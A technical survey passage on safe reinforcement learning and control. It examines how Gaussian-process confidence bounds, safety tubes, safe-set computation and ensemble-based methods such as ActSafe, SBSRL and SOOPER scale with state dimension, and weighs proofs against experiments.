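### From information gain to interval width

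If the kernel's variance is 1, it follows from the earlier formula for mutual information that the squares of the GP's standard deviations just before each of n readings add up to at most 2γ/ln(1 + 1/λ²). An average is never larger than the root of the mean square, so the average standard deviation is at most

√(2γ / (n·ln(1 + 1/λ²)))

An interval has a width of 2βσ, and in the classical formulas β grows like √γ. The average width therefore grows no faster than γ/√n. For a Matérn kernel,

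γ/√n ≈ n^((d − 2ν)/(4ν + 2d))

which shrinks only if d is below 2ν. With ν = 5/2, the classical bound shrinks for the pendulum, as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. For the cart-pole it stays constant, and for the drone it grows. The same condition limits the completeness proofs for safe exploration, which need β²·γ to grow more slowly than n. With a Matérn kernel and the classical β, that also requires d to be below 2ν.

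Earlier, looser estimates of γ made the problem look worse. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), the limit known from 2010 had d(d+1) in place of d in the exponent. For the pendulum, this gives n^0.71 instead of n^0.375, so the bound on the average width would have grown as n increased, even with three inputs.

For the squared-exponential kernel, γ/√n eventually shrinks regardless of the number of dimensions. With all constants set to one, it falls below 1 after about 10⁷ readings for the pendulum, 10¹² for the cart-pole and 10⁴⁸ for the drone. The real constants depend on the length-scales and could change these numbers greatly.

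More state variables also mean that more intervals have to hold at the same time, but this adds little difficulty. To keep the 90% guarantee that Jagdt and colleagues give for the pendulum, each of the drone's 12 variables needs a δ of 0.1/12 instead of 0.05. Before the first reading, this raises the noise term in β only from 2.45 to 3.09.

### What tighter analyses recover

The intervals may shrink even if the bound does not. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, suspected that the proofs make the bound too loose. They noted that if someone fixes all the inputs before seeing any data, a term of order √(d·log n) can replace √γ in β. For a million readings from the drone, again ignoring constants, the term falls from 193 to 15.

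Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, found a remedy for adaptive data. GP-UCB searches for the best of many options with unknown rewards by always trying the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Whitehouse and colleagues set the noise level s in the GP's formulas higher than the actual noise in the readings. This increases the GP's standard deviations but reduces the noise term in β, which is proportional to 1/s. If s² grows as n^(d/(2ν+2d)), the two effects balance and the average width shrinks as n^(−ν/(2ν+2d)) for every dimension d.

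The classical condition that d be below 2ν therefore came from a weakness in one analysis. In the improved result, however, s depends on how many readings the controller will take, so a controller that runs indefinitely would have to raise s from time to time and divide δ among the resulting models.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, prove that no β that works for every kernel can avoid the √γ term. Their example has only two input dimensions, and the unknown function is linear in the first and does not depend on the second. The learner chooses where to sample in response to the noise, so that the errors accumulate at one point fixed in advance. With a probability of at least 6/11, the error there is of order B + (R/λ)·√γ standard deviations, where R is the limit on the noise. Whether β could be smaller for Matérn and squared-exponential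 kernels remains an open question.

An exploring controller has no reason to choose such unfavourable inputs. It could also partly satisfy the condition for fixed data. If the system is deterministic, the state is known exactly and the model stays frozen during an episode, then noise in the episode's readings cannot affect where the controller takes them. A GP built from that episode alone can therefore use the smaller multiplier. Vakili and colleagues describe a similar method for optimisation that resets the GP before each batch of readings, but each new GP ignores the earlier data.

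### Limits that no algorithm can beat

No analysis can remove all of the dependence on dimension. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove a limit on any method that searches for the best option through noisy trials. For every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed, bounded region, some function within the norm bound makes the method's total regret after T trials at least of order √(T·γ/log T). The proof constructs functions that differ only by a small peak at an unknown place and shows that no method can tell them apart well enough from T noisy trials.

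For a Matérn kernel on a cube, the average regret cannot fall faster than T^(−ν/(2ν+d)). Several methods more complicated than GP-UCB reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. Learning control includes choosing an input whose outcome is unknown as a special case, so a controller that aims for near-optimal performance faces the same limit.

Noise accounts for part of the data needed. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) analyses noise-free readings, for which the GP's standard deviations shrink roughly as n^(−ν/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows how many times more data is needed to halve the average width or regret in each case, for ν = 5/2.

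| Case | Rate | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical bound on interval width | n^(−(2ν−d)/(4ν+2d)) | 256 | No reduction | No reduction |
| Noise level adjusted as by Whitehouse and colleagues | n^(−ν/(2ν+2d)) | 21 | 64 | 28,500 |
| Limit on regret for any method, Ma and Scarlett | n^(−ν/(2ν+d)) | 9 | 16 | 340 |
| Noise-free readings | n^(−ν/d) | 2.3 | 4 | 84 |

Better statistics can thus reduce the drone's factor from 28,500 to 340 at best. More accurate sensors reduce it further, but it still grows exponentially with d.

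*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* compares the measured growth of total regret in simulated control tasks with predicted exponents of 9/10, 11/14 and 13/18 for Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2. These exponents equal (ν+d)/(2ν+d) with d = 4. At the predicted rates, halving the average regret takes about 1,000 times as much data with the roughest kernel and about 12 times as much with the smoothest.

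### Ellipsoids in twelve dimensions

The trajectory tube lies in a state space of dimension p, where p is 2 for the pendulum, 4 for the cart-pole and 12 for the drone. At every step, SafeMPC encloses a box of possible model errors in a larger ellipsoid.

Stretching the axes turns any box into a cube with half-width 1 and leaves the ratio of volumes unchanged. The smallest ellipsoid around a cube is unique, so it must share the cube's symmetries, and that makes it a ball. The ball has to reach the corners, which are at a distance of √p from the centre. Dividing its volume by the cube's volume of 2^p gives

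(π·p/4)^(p/2) / (p/2)!

for even p. The ratio is 1.6 for the pendulum, 4.9 for the cart-pole and about 970 for the drone.

The volume overstates the harm, because a constraint on one variable depends only on how far the set extends in that direction. The ellipsoid extends √p times as far as the box, which is 1.4, 2 and 3.5 times for the three systems. The more serious effect comes from repetition. In the 2018 version of SafeMPC, even if feedback cancels the known dynamics perfectly, the largest distance r from the ellipsoid's centre to its edge becomes

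r′ = √p·(β·σ + L·r)

so the tube stays bounded only if L, the limit on the slope of g, is below 1/√p. That is 0.71 for the pendulum, 0.5 for the cart-pole and 0.29 for the drone. With β·σ = 0.1 and L = 0.3, r after four steps is 0.24, 0.44 and 1.47, and only the drone's tube keeps growing without limit.

This obstacle comes from the construction, and the scalar tube of Dubied and colleagues avoids it. Their tube also uses a scalar in place of a symmetric matrix that has 3 distinct entries for the pendulum, 10 for the cart-pole and 78 for the drone.

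However, some of the work moves to the offline design of the metric. If the possible slopes of the unknown function form a box and the function depends on all state variables, the designer must check the matrix inequality at 2^p corners, which is 4,096 for the drone. The inequality must also hold at every permitted state and input.

### What a safe set costs

SafeMPC assumes that a safe set is given, so its theorem does not account for the computation needed to find one. The most thorough approach is to divide the state space into a grid, store at each point whether a safe continuation exists, and update the points until nothing changes. With 100 values per axis, the grid has 10⁴ points for the pendulum, 10⁸ for the cart-pole and 10²⁴ for the drone. At eight bytes per point, the cart-pole's table takes 0.8 gigabytes. Each update also has to try different inputs at every point, and for the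 drone, ten values per rotor give 10,000 combinations.

Verifying a given controller with a Lyapunov function removes the search over inputs but not the grid. The margin in the test of Berkenkamp and colleagues is proportional to τ, the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. In a cubic grid with spacing s, that distance is s·√p/2, because the centre of a cell moves further from its corners as p grows. A region from −1 to 1 on every axis with τ = 0.01 therefore requires

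(100·√p)^p

points. A computer that checks a million points a second needs 0.02 seconds for the pendulum, 27 minutes for the cart-pole and about 10¹⁷ years for the drone. Coarser cells are enough where the function falls steeply, but the number of cells still grows exponentially.

Neither amount of computation is a minimum, because SafeMPC needs only some safe set, not the largest one. An engineer can compute an LQR controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearised drone with matrix operations whose computation grows roughly as p³, and 12³ is only 1,728. The certified region may be small, however, because the engineer has to bound the curvature and the model error throughout it.

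The tube's width matters more when the safe set is small. Suppose the certified region is a ball of radius R and the safe set is the largest cube inside it, with half-width R/√p. The last ellipsoid of a plan must fit into that cube, and it extends √p times as far as the box of errors it encloses. The errors at the end of the plan can therefore be at most R/p in each variable, which is a half, a quarter or a twelfth of the radius for p = 2, 4 or 12. A polytope with more sides would waste less of the ball.

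### Computing time and memory

Each step of fitting an exact GP's kernel takes about n³ operations for n readings. With ten readings per axis and a computer that performs 10¹² operations a second, one step takes a millisecond for the pendulum, 17 minutes for the cart-pole and 10³⁶ seconds for the drone. The table of kernel values takes up 8 megabytes for the pendulum, 80 gigabytes for the cart-pole and about 10³³ bytes for the drone.

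With the trigonometric approximation of Jagdt and colleagues, the amount of computation depends on the number of features instead, but that number also rises with d. The method needs only one frequency from each opposite pair on the grid. If it covers all frequencies within ten grid steps of zero, the number it keeps is about half the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 10. That is about 2,100 frequencies for the pendulum, 263,000 for the cart-pole and 10¹⁵ for the drone.

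At two features per frequency, the cart-pole's 526,000 features outnumber its 100,000 readings, so the exact GP would be cheaper there.

The same cut-off is also less accurate in high dimensions. For a squared-exponential kernel whose length-scale is about a twelfth of the period, the weight of a single frequency at ten steps is a millionth of its peak. But many more frequencies lie beyond that radius when d is large, so the discarded share of the total weight rises from about 0.0004% for the pendulum to 0.004% for the cart-pole and 3.5% for the drone. Jagdt and colleagues' limit on the resulting error is 0.004·B for the pendulum and 0.013·B for the cart-pole, where B is the norm bound. For the drone, it is 0.37·B even with 10¹⁵ frequencies.

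However, the cut-off can be higher in some directions than in others. Jagdt and colleagues scale the frequencies by the length-scale in each direction, so a direction in which g hardly varies needs few of them. If g varied noticeably in only three of the drone's sixteen directions, the number of frequencies would be close to the pendulum's.

### Structure that removes dimensions

Physical knowledge often shows that g depends on only some of the variables. In the quadrotor simulation of Dubied and colleagues, the state and input together have eight dimensions, but the unknown lift near the ground depends only on the position, and its direction is known. One GP with two effective inputs was therefore enough, and it started from 52 readings. A grid of ten readings per axis would have 100 points in two dimensions and 10⁸ in eight.

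Leaving irrelevant variables in the kernel is harmful, even with plenty of data. The squared-exponential kernel's RKHS contains no constant function except zero, so if the kernel includes a variable that a nonzero function ignores, the function is outside the RKHS and no finite norm bound B is valid. With a product of exponential kernels (ν = 1/2), the norm is finite, but each irrelevant variable multiplies it by √2 on a region two length-scales long. Thirteen irrelevant variables therefore multiply B by about 90.

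Additive structure helps when every variable matters but not all of them interact. Suppose the drone's model error is the sum of a drag force that depends on three velocities, a ground effect that depends on height and total thrust, and an error in each rotor that depends only on that rotor's input. With ten readings per axis, the numbers of readings add up to 1,000 + 100 + 40 = 1,140 instead of multiplying to 10¹⁶. But the sum is an assumption. If drag changes close to the ground, g does not have this form, and the narrower intervals may exclude it.

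A better prior model helps more as d grows. The bump argument requires (B/ε)^(d/ν) readings, so with ν = 5/2, making the norm B ten times smaller divides the number of readings by 16 for the pendulum, 100 for the cart-pole and 2.5 million for the drone. If B is no larger than the tolerated error, no readings are needed, because a kernel with variance 1 keeps |g| at or below B everywhere.

The last way to reduce the data needed is to learn only what a task requires. A flight path is a line, however many dimensions it runs through. If ten readings cover its length and the tube around it is narrower than the distance over which one reading is informative, ten readings may be enough for the drone. If the tube is twice as wide as that distance in each of the other 15 directions, the number rises to 10·2¹⁵, about 330,000. For the pendulum, it rises only to 40. A narrow tube therefore reduces the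 data needed, and needing less data makes it easier to keep the tube narrow.

In optimisation, *Gaussian Process bandits with adaptive discretization* (2017) makes this idea precise by replacing the input dimension D in its regret bound with D̃, a number between 0 and D that depends on the function itself. For the exponential kernel, the total regret grows at most as n^((2D̃+1)/(2D̃+2)). The exponent is 1/2 at D̃ = 0 and 0.97 at D̃ = 16. D̃ is not known beforehand, so it may become clear only during the search whether the problem is easy.

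### Whether dimension is the cause

High dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for these difficulties. The norm bound of 20 that Jagdt and colleagues used for their pendulum made β larger than 20 with only three inputs. Dry friction in a pendulum is a worse problem, because the force jumps when the motion reverses. Functions in the RKHS of a continuous kernel cannot jump, so no value of B is large enough. A drone with sixteen inputs, however, could use a fixed margin without learning if its model error were known to be small.

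A long planning horizon can make the method fail even in one dimension. In the earlier example with one state variable, a growth factor of 1.5 made the tube over a hundred times wider by the tenth step than after the first. A drone whose feedback keeps the factor below 1 can plan much further ahead. A larger state also does not always require a longer plan. Steering p state variables to chosen values with q inputs generally takes at least p/q steps, so the plan lengthens when there are few inputs for many state variables. The minimum is two steps for the pendulum, four for the cart-pole and three for the drone.

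Contact with the ground violates the smoothness assumption in any number of dimensions. When a ball bounces, its velocity changes sign almost instantly. Suppose the model error goes from −1 to 1 metre per second as the height changes by one millimetre, and the squared-exponential kernel has a length-scale of ten centimetres and a variance of 1. The error function must then have a norm of at least 200. A shorter length-scale reduces the norm, but each reading then gives little information about inputs more than a few millimetres away, so the model needs far more readings everywhere else. An engineer can avoid the jump by using a separate model for each contact state, provided the controller knows when contact begins.

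Contact gets harder to handle as dimension increases. Each foot of a four-footed robot can be on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations. Each combination has different dynamics and needs its own data. The robot's tube may also cover several combinations at once if the planner cannot predict the time step at which a foot will land.

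## High-dimensional control and what remains of the guarantee

Three camera images of 64 by 64 pixels contain 12,288 numbers. A robot that steers by such images can hardly use a GP over pixels, and no engineer could write down a polytope of safe images. Researchers working on such robots have kept SafeMPC's central idea of acting only when an uncertain model predicts an acceptable outcome, but they have changed most of its premises. Neural networks replace the GP, and a cautious policy replaces the safe set. In most of these methods, a limit on average cost also replaces δ-safety.

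### A limit on average cost

These methods use the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, with a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode. By their theorems, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. δ limits the chance that the learned model is wrong, and the expectation averages over the random noise within an episode.

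In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the usual safety limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode. If each step in contact with an obstacle counts as 1 toward that limit, a robot may spend 25 steps of every episode in contact. To keep the chance of any contact below 5% over 75 episodes, the limit would need to be about 0.0007.

An episode also ends with a reset, so the system does not have to be recoverable at the last step. For example, a pendulum at rest at 40 degrees would pass even if the controller could not recover it from there.

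In return, the weaker demand avoids the exponential growth of SafeMPC's tube. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every step adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_w. If two models predict next states that differ by much less than σ_w, the noise makes their runs almost indistinguishable. Over T steps with a cost of at most C_max each, the expected costs under two models f and f′ therefore differ by at most

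T · C_max · E[ Σ ‖f − f′‖ / σ_w ]

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. For a fixed model error, this grows as T². Vignola and colleagues note that if they assumed only sub-Gaussian noise and limits on the slopes, the data required would grow exponentially with T.

The bound still requires a very accurate model. With a noise level of 0.1, 100 steps and a maximum cost of 1, the two models must agree to within 0.00001 at every step for the bound on the difference to fall to 1. Averaging the noise down to that level takes about 100 million readings at a single input. The bound gets looser as the noise decreases, and it is useless for the deterministic systems that SafeMPC assumes.

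### Ensembles and assumed calibration

An ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs serves as the prediction, and the spread between them as the standard deviation σ. Training an ensemble on millions of readings is routine, but an exact GP becomes too slow with far fewer.

The safety proofs require the model to be well calibrated, which is essentially SafeMPC's premise that the true value lies within β·σ of the prediction at every input. This follows from the norm bound B and the kernel if the model is a GP, but is an assumption if the model is an ensemble.

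The assumption can fail badly away from the data. A GP with a common kernel returns to its prior standard deviation there, but nothing forces the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks to differ. Suppose five networks predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 at an unfamiliar input where the true value is 0.9. Their standard deviation is about 0.006, so the interval contains the true value only if β is at least 63. Engineers can recalibrate an ensemble by widening its intervals until they cover enough held-out readings. But this tests the intervals only in the region where those readings were taken, so it has the same weakness as fitting a GP's kernel to data from a pendulum that has never leaned more than 5 degrees.

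As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, prove a theorem for GPs and then run a modified algorithm with ensembles. In the version they analyse, the safe set contains policies instead of states:

1. The learner starts with at least one policy that is known to meet the budget.
2. After each episode, it updates the GP and computes the highest expected cost of each policy under any function within the GP bounds.
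3. It adds policies so similar to a certified one that the difference cannot use up the remaining budget.
4. It runs the policy in the set whose predicted path is the most uncertain.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and chooses the policy in the set with the best reward.

The theorem limits expected cost in every episode and guarantees a nearly optimal policy among those the learner can reach within a given number of expansions. But the number of episodes it requires is proportional to T⁶, where T is the number of steps per episode, and T⁶ is 10¹⁸ for an episode of 1,000 steps. The number of episodes must also grow faster than γ·β⁴, where γ is the information gain. The classical β grows like √γ, so γ·β⁴ grows like γ³, and the smoothness parameter ν of a Matérn kernel must then exceed the input dimension d. With ν = 5/2, this condition fails even for the pendulum.

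As and colleagues tested the GP version on a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each. It incurred no costs during learning, while a version that planned with only the GP's mean was unsafe. The pendulum task had a budget of zero for exceeding an angular velocity of 6. With a zero budget, a limit on expected cost is as strict as a state constraint, because a non-negative cost can average zero only if it is practically always zero. However, the theorem also assumes normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so every policy has some chance of exceeding the velocity. No policy could then meet the budget, including the safe initial policy that the theorem requires.

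For camera images, the practical version compresses each image into a short code and trains an ensemble of recurrent networks to predict how the code changes. The policy has 750,000 parameters. The learner adds λ times the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost instead of searching for the worst model. The theory gives a value of λ that makes this estimate pessimistic enough, but As and colleagues tune λ by hand. To keep each update within the budget, the optimiser uses a logarithmic barrier, which penalises policies more heavily as their cost approaches the budget.

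They ran this version on Safety Gym tasks for 5 million steps. They did not count violations during the first 200,000 steps, because a network with random weights cannot yet predict danger. After that, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less often than three other methods (LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO), with a slightly lower reward than LAMBDA. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, it exceeded the limit once. Violations were judged on the average of 50 episodes after each round of training, so a single episode could go far over the limit without counting as a violation.

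### Safety on every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues replace the search for the worst model with a finite sample, as in the sampled GP functions described earlier, but apply it to policies and expected cost. Their algorithm, SBSRL, first draws M functions from the GP around the prior model. In each episode it then proceeds as follows:

1. It clips every sampled function to the current GP bounds.
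2. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under the GP's mean, among those with an expected cost of at most d − Δ under every sampled function.
3. It also requires the policy's predicted path to have at least a set amount of model uncertainty.
4. It runs the policy for one episode and adds the readings to the data.
5. If no policy meets both conditions, it ends exploration, drops the uncertainty condition and returns the best remaining policy.

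As before, a large enough sample very probably contains a function close to the true one. The margin Δ, which follows from the bound given earlier, covers the remaining difference in cost. The third step replaces the usual exploration bonus, which always adds a reward for uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already visits uncertain states, SBSRL runs it unchanged.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. The proof still assumes the norm bound B and a correct kernel. Instead of a safe set and a backup controller, it assumes that some policy meets the budget, with a margin, for every function within the initial bounds implied by B. This is a strong assumption when B is large, because the bounds are then wide before any data are collected.

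The formula for the required number of samples is similar to the earlier one for sampled GP functions, but its exponent contains p·(B²/2 + φ), where p is the number of state variables. Even without the tolerance term φ, the formula with B = 2 and δ = 0.05 requires 162 samples for the pendulum, about 8,900 for the cart-pole and 79 billion for the twelve-variable drone. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their GP experiments. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

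Their main GP experiments also depart from the theorem by drawing each transition independently, which is fast but, as Vignola and colleagues say, not covered by the theory. In a separate comparison on the pendulum and the cart-pole, they sampled whole functions and kept them throughout learning, as the theorem requires, though again only 30 of them. Neither scheme led to violations, and the rewards were similar. A third scheme, which drew new functions from the updated GP before each episode, led to slight violations on the cart-pole.

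In the hardware test, a small race car controlled at 60 steps a second had to reach a target behind some tyres. The car has seven state variables and two inputs, but delays in the motors and cameras mean that the latest measurement alone is not enough. The controller therefore uses a sliding window of 45 numbers from past states and inputs. An ensemble of five networks replaced the GP.

Before learning online, Vignola and colleagues recorded 25,000 transitions with a safe but slow policy, about seven minutes of driving. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a budget of 15 to allow light contact with the tyres. SBSRL drove better than the initial policy and stayed within the budget, whereas a version that checked only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs.

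No theorem covers this run. Vignola and colleagues write that the ensemble version "does not inherit the GP theorems". Even if the real car behaved like a sixth random draw from the same source as the five networks, it would have a one-in-six chance of incurring a higher cost than all five, so the result depends on how much margin the chosen policy leaves. Three learning runs without a violation rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63% per run.

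Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on five simulated tasks, which included a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five initial models from recorded data and ran five online experiments from each model. SBSRL stayed within the budget in all of these experiments. MBPO, a similar learner without added caution, exceeded it in some tasks. If the 25 runs per task were independent, they would rule out failure rates above 11%, but they are not fully independent because each group of five shares an initial model.

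### A cautious policy from a simulator

A simulator can provide what SafeMPC's engineer has to supply by hand, namely a controller that is safe from the start. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, first train a policy to be cautious in a simulator or on recorded data, and then let a second policy learn on the real system. Their algorithm, SOOPER, decides at every step which of the two acts:

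1. The learning policy proposes an input.
2. The controller predicts the cost of applying that input and following the cautious policy from then on, with a penalty for model uncertainty.
3. It adds the cost already incurred in this episode.
4. If the total is below the budget, the controller applies the proposal. Otherwise, the cautious policy acts.

Between episodes, the learning policy trains on simulated runs in the learned model. Each run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and its final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would collect from then on. This rewards the learning policy for finding better behaviour that doesn't trigger a handover.

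The cautious policy serves as the backup controller, as in SafeMPC, but no safe set has to be specified because the predicted cost is used to check each state separately. The proof instead assumes that the cautious policy stays within the budget for every system within a stated distance of the simulator. These systems form a fixed set of models, as in robust control. If the real floor is more slippery than any floor in the set, the cautious policy may be unsafe too.

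Wendl and colleagues state a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The switching rule as printed does not seem to ensure this, even with a perfect model. Suppose the budget is 1 and the learning policy proposes a manoeuvre with a 45% chance of a collision that costs 2. The predicted cost is 0.9, so the controller allows it. If there is no collision, the recorded cost is still zero, so the controller allows the manoeuvre again. Up to two attempts have an expected cost of about 1.4, and a policy that keeps trying until it collides has an expected cost of 2.

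The recorded cost leaves out risks that did not end in a collision. One remedy would be to count each manoeuvre's added expected cost against the budget, whatever the outcome. The second attempt would then bring the total to 1.8, and the controller would reject it.

The theorem also discounts costs, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. For seven state variables, a β of 3, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost and kernel variance of 1, the uncertainty penalty in the proof is about 10,800 times the model's standard deviation at every step. A budget of 25 then allows an average standard deviation of only about 0.00002.

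The proof that SOOPER approaches the best permitted performance needs a stricter smoothness condition than ActSafe's, because the number of episodes N must grow faster than γ⁷. For a Matérn kernel, this requires ν to exceed 3d, so ν must be above 9 for the pendulum and above 27 for a car with seven state variables and two inputs.

In its experiments, SOOPER uses an ensemble, so its safety depends on the assumption that the ensemble is calibrated and on test results. Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies with deliberately wrong dynamics on five simulated tasks, then continued training with the correct dynamics. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget in every task. They compared it with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with two standard methods that do not guarantee safety during learning. SOOPER performed about as well as or better than each of these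 methods that met the budget.

The SOOPER experiments also include a cart-pole seen through three stacked 64-by-64 grey images. An image encoder trained beforehand reduced the 12,288 pixels to a shorter code, so the dynamics model did not have to predict every pixel. This makes the problem manageable but adds the assumption that the encoder gives different codes to images that call for different actions. If it doesn't, no confidence interval on the code will reveal the danger.

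On the real race car, the cautious policy came from a simulator based on textbook physics. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the measured cost within the budget. A separate experiment in simulation tested whether the cautious policy helps learning as well as safety. When the goal was halved in size, learners that started from scratch failed to find a good policy within 200 episodes. A learner that started from the cautious policy but used braking as its fallback stayed safe but improved more slowly than SOOPER.

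### Learned feasible regions

Reachability analysis keeps the strict constraint that average-cost methods give up. For every state, it computes a value that shows whether some controller can avoid failure from there under all permitted disturbances. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that the classical grid-based computation works only in low dimensions.

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin presented in 2020, avoids the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the reachability equation at randomly chosen states. The network can handle more state variables than a grid, but it only approximates the solution, so a state may be unsafe even if its computed value indicates safety. Shinde and colleagues add that such methods need a precise model and a lot of computing time for each new value function, which makes them a poor fit for a robot that is still learning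 its dynamics.

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) learn the dynamics and require the state to satisfy the constraints at all times. Their model assigns to each state and input a set of possible next states, which must contain the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-input pairs whose states satisfy the constraints and from which every possible next state is also in the zone. The method computes the largest such zone, collects data inside it, uses the data to rule out possible next states, and repeats.

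The earlier example with the next state 1.2·x + u + g(x) and inputs between −1 and 1 shows how the zone grows. Suppose exact readings show that g is zero for all x between −1 and 1, and that its slope is at most 0.3. Further out, |g| is then at most 0.3·(|x| − 1). The system can stay between −X and X if

1.2·X − 1 + 0.3·(X − 1) ≤ X

which holds up to X = 2.6. If readings in the new zone are also zero, the limit rises to 3.56, then to 4.14 and 4.48, and approaches 5. That is also the limit for a controller that knows g exactly, so in this example exploration finds everything there is to find.

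Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks, that the model never becomes more uncertain, and that both converge to an equilibrium where neither can improve the other. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, a limit on the slope, a correct initial model and a system that can be started in any state. Finding the least uncertain model exactly is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm removes only transitions that pass a simpler, sufficient test. The resulting model is somewhat more uncertain than necessary, which makes the algorithm more cautious.

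In the reported experiments, the method had no violations on classic control tasks and converged within a few iterations, but these are small systems. The learner has only a limit on the slope, so it needs closely spaced measurements throughout the zone, and their number grows exponentially with the input dimension. This method keeps more of SafeMPC's guarantee than the others in this section, but it does the least to address the difficulty of high dimensions.

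Shinde and colleagues instead assume that all transition probabilities are known and use a GP to learn which states are unsafe. For a finite number of states, they require a guaranteed way back to the initial safe set through safe states only, much like SafeMPC's return trajectory. They relax this condition for continuous states, and they demonstrated the approach on a real robot arm handling unknown objects.

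### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the model with a set of test runs. An engineer runs a fixed controller 99 times and records the model's largest prediction error in each run. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds all 99 recorded errors is at most 1%.

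Because each number describes a whole run, the limit covers all steps of the next run together. If the predicted path, widened by that limit, respects the constraints, the real path also respects them with at least 99% probability. This is closer to δ-safety than a limit on expected cost. The guarantee requires no kernel or norm bound, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the dimension. A poor model widens the limit but does not invalidate the guarantee.

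The requirement that runs take place "under the same conditions" is the weak point, because a learning controller changes its policy after each episode and deliberately visits new states. Errors recorded under the old policy are therefore a poor guide to errors under the new one. Recording 99 new runs would mean running the new policy before its error limit is known. Vignola and colleagues accordingly describe conformal guarantees as typically post hoc.

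The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded. In about one set in twenty, the actual chance of exceeding the limit is above 3%. If the same limit has to cover the next 75 runs, the chance that at least one exceeds it is as high as 43%. The method suits a controller that has finished learning, or the cautious policy before learning starts, but it doesn't directly cover the exploration in between.

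### Proofs or tests

Researchers disagree about how much a safety proof is worth when nobody can verify its assumptions. Some of the support for relying on tests comes from the theorists' own papers. Wenzel and colleagues concede that reasonable prior knowledge does not generally give an upper bound on the RKHS norm, and Koller and colleagues replaced the theoretical β with 2. As and colleagues add that methods that maintain an explicit safe set work for simple controllers with a handful of parameters but are hard to extend beyond them.

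The best evidence on this side comes from systems that have been run. An image-based policy with 750,000 parameters and a race car with 45 inputs to its model both learned with few or no recorded violations of their budgets. No theorem covered either system, so confidence in them comes from the fact that they worked. If the engineers had insisted on the penalties and sample sizes the theory requires, neither system would have explored at all.

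Defenders of proofs can reply that the tests were easy to pass. The budgets allowed collisions, the results are averages, and the hardware studies used three and five seeds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 10,000 ends in failure, an engineer needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or 400 learning runs as long as the race car's. After a change to the tyres or the training method, the engineer has to start the count again. Yang and colleagues argue that strict safety requires every possible next state to be safe, including the improbable ones. A short test is likely to miss those improbable states.

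The defenders also argue that a proof shows which assumption to check, and ActSafe and SBSRL both support this. Their proofs depend on planning for the whole range of plausible models, and in both studies costs rose when the planner used only the average model. A sceptic can answer that experiments were needed to show this, and that cautious engineers allowed for model errors long before there was a theorem about it.

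Proofs can also contain mistakes. The formula for β with the factor 4λ can give intervals that are too narrow, and SOOPER's switching rule appears to permit more risk than its theorem states. A reader can find such mistakes with pen and paper before any robot moves, whereas an experiment would reveal the problem with the switching rule only if the learning policy happened to take risky actions repeatedly.

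Engineers can apply a strict method to a system with many variables when they know which part of the physics is uncertain. Dubied and colleagues had this knowledge for their quadrotor, so they needed a GP with only two effective inputs. Engineers rarely have it for camera images, and in that case the sceptics are right that a δ-safety proof for the complete learning system is out of reach for now.

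The remaining disagreement is partly about what to test. Vignola and colleagues criticise earlier methods for replacing an intractable worst-case search with heuristics and so losing the guarantee, yet their car relies on an ensemble for the same practical reasons. The interval checks suggested earlier for the cart-pole could reveal with little effort that the ensemble is miscalibrated, although finite data cannot prove that it is calibrated. A car that makes 60 predictions a second would provide 3,600 checks a minute, most of them without a collision.
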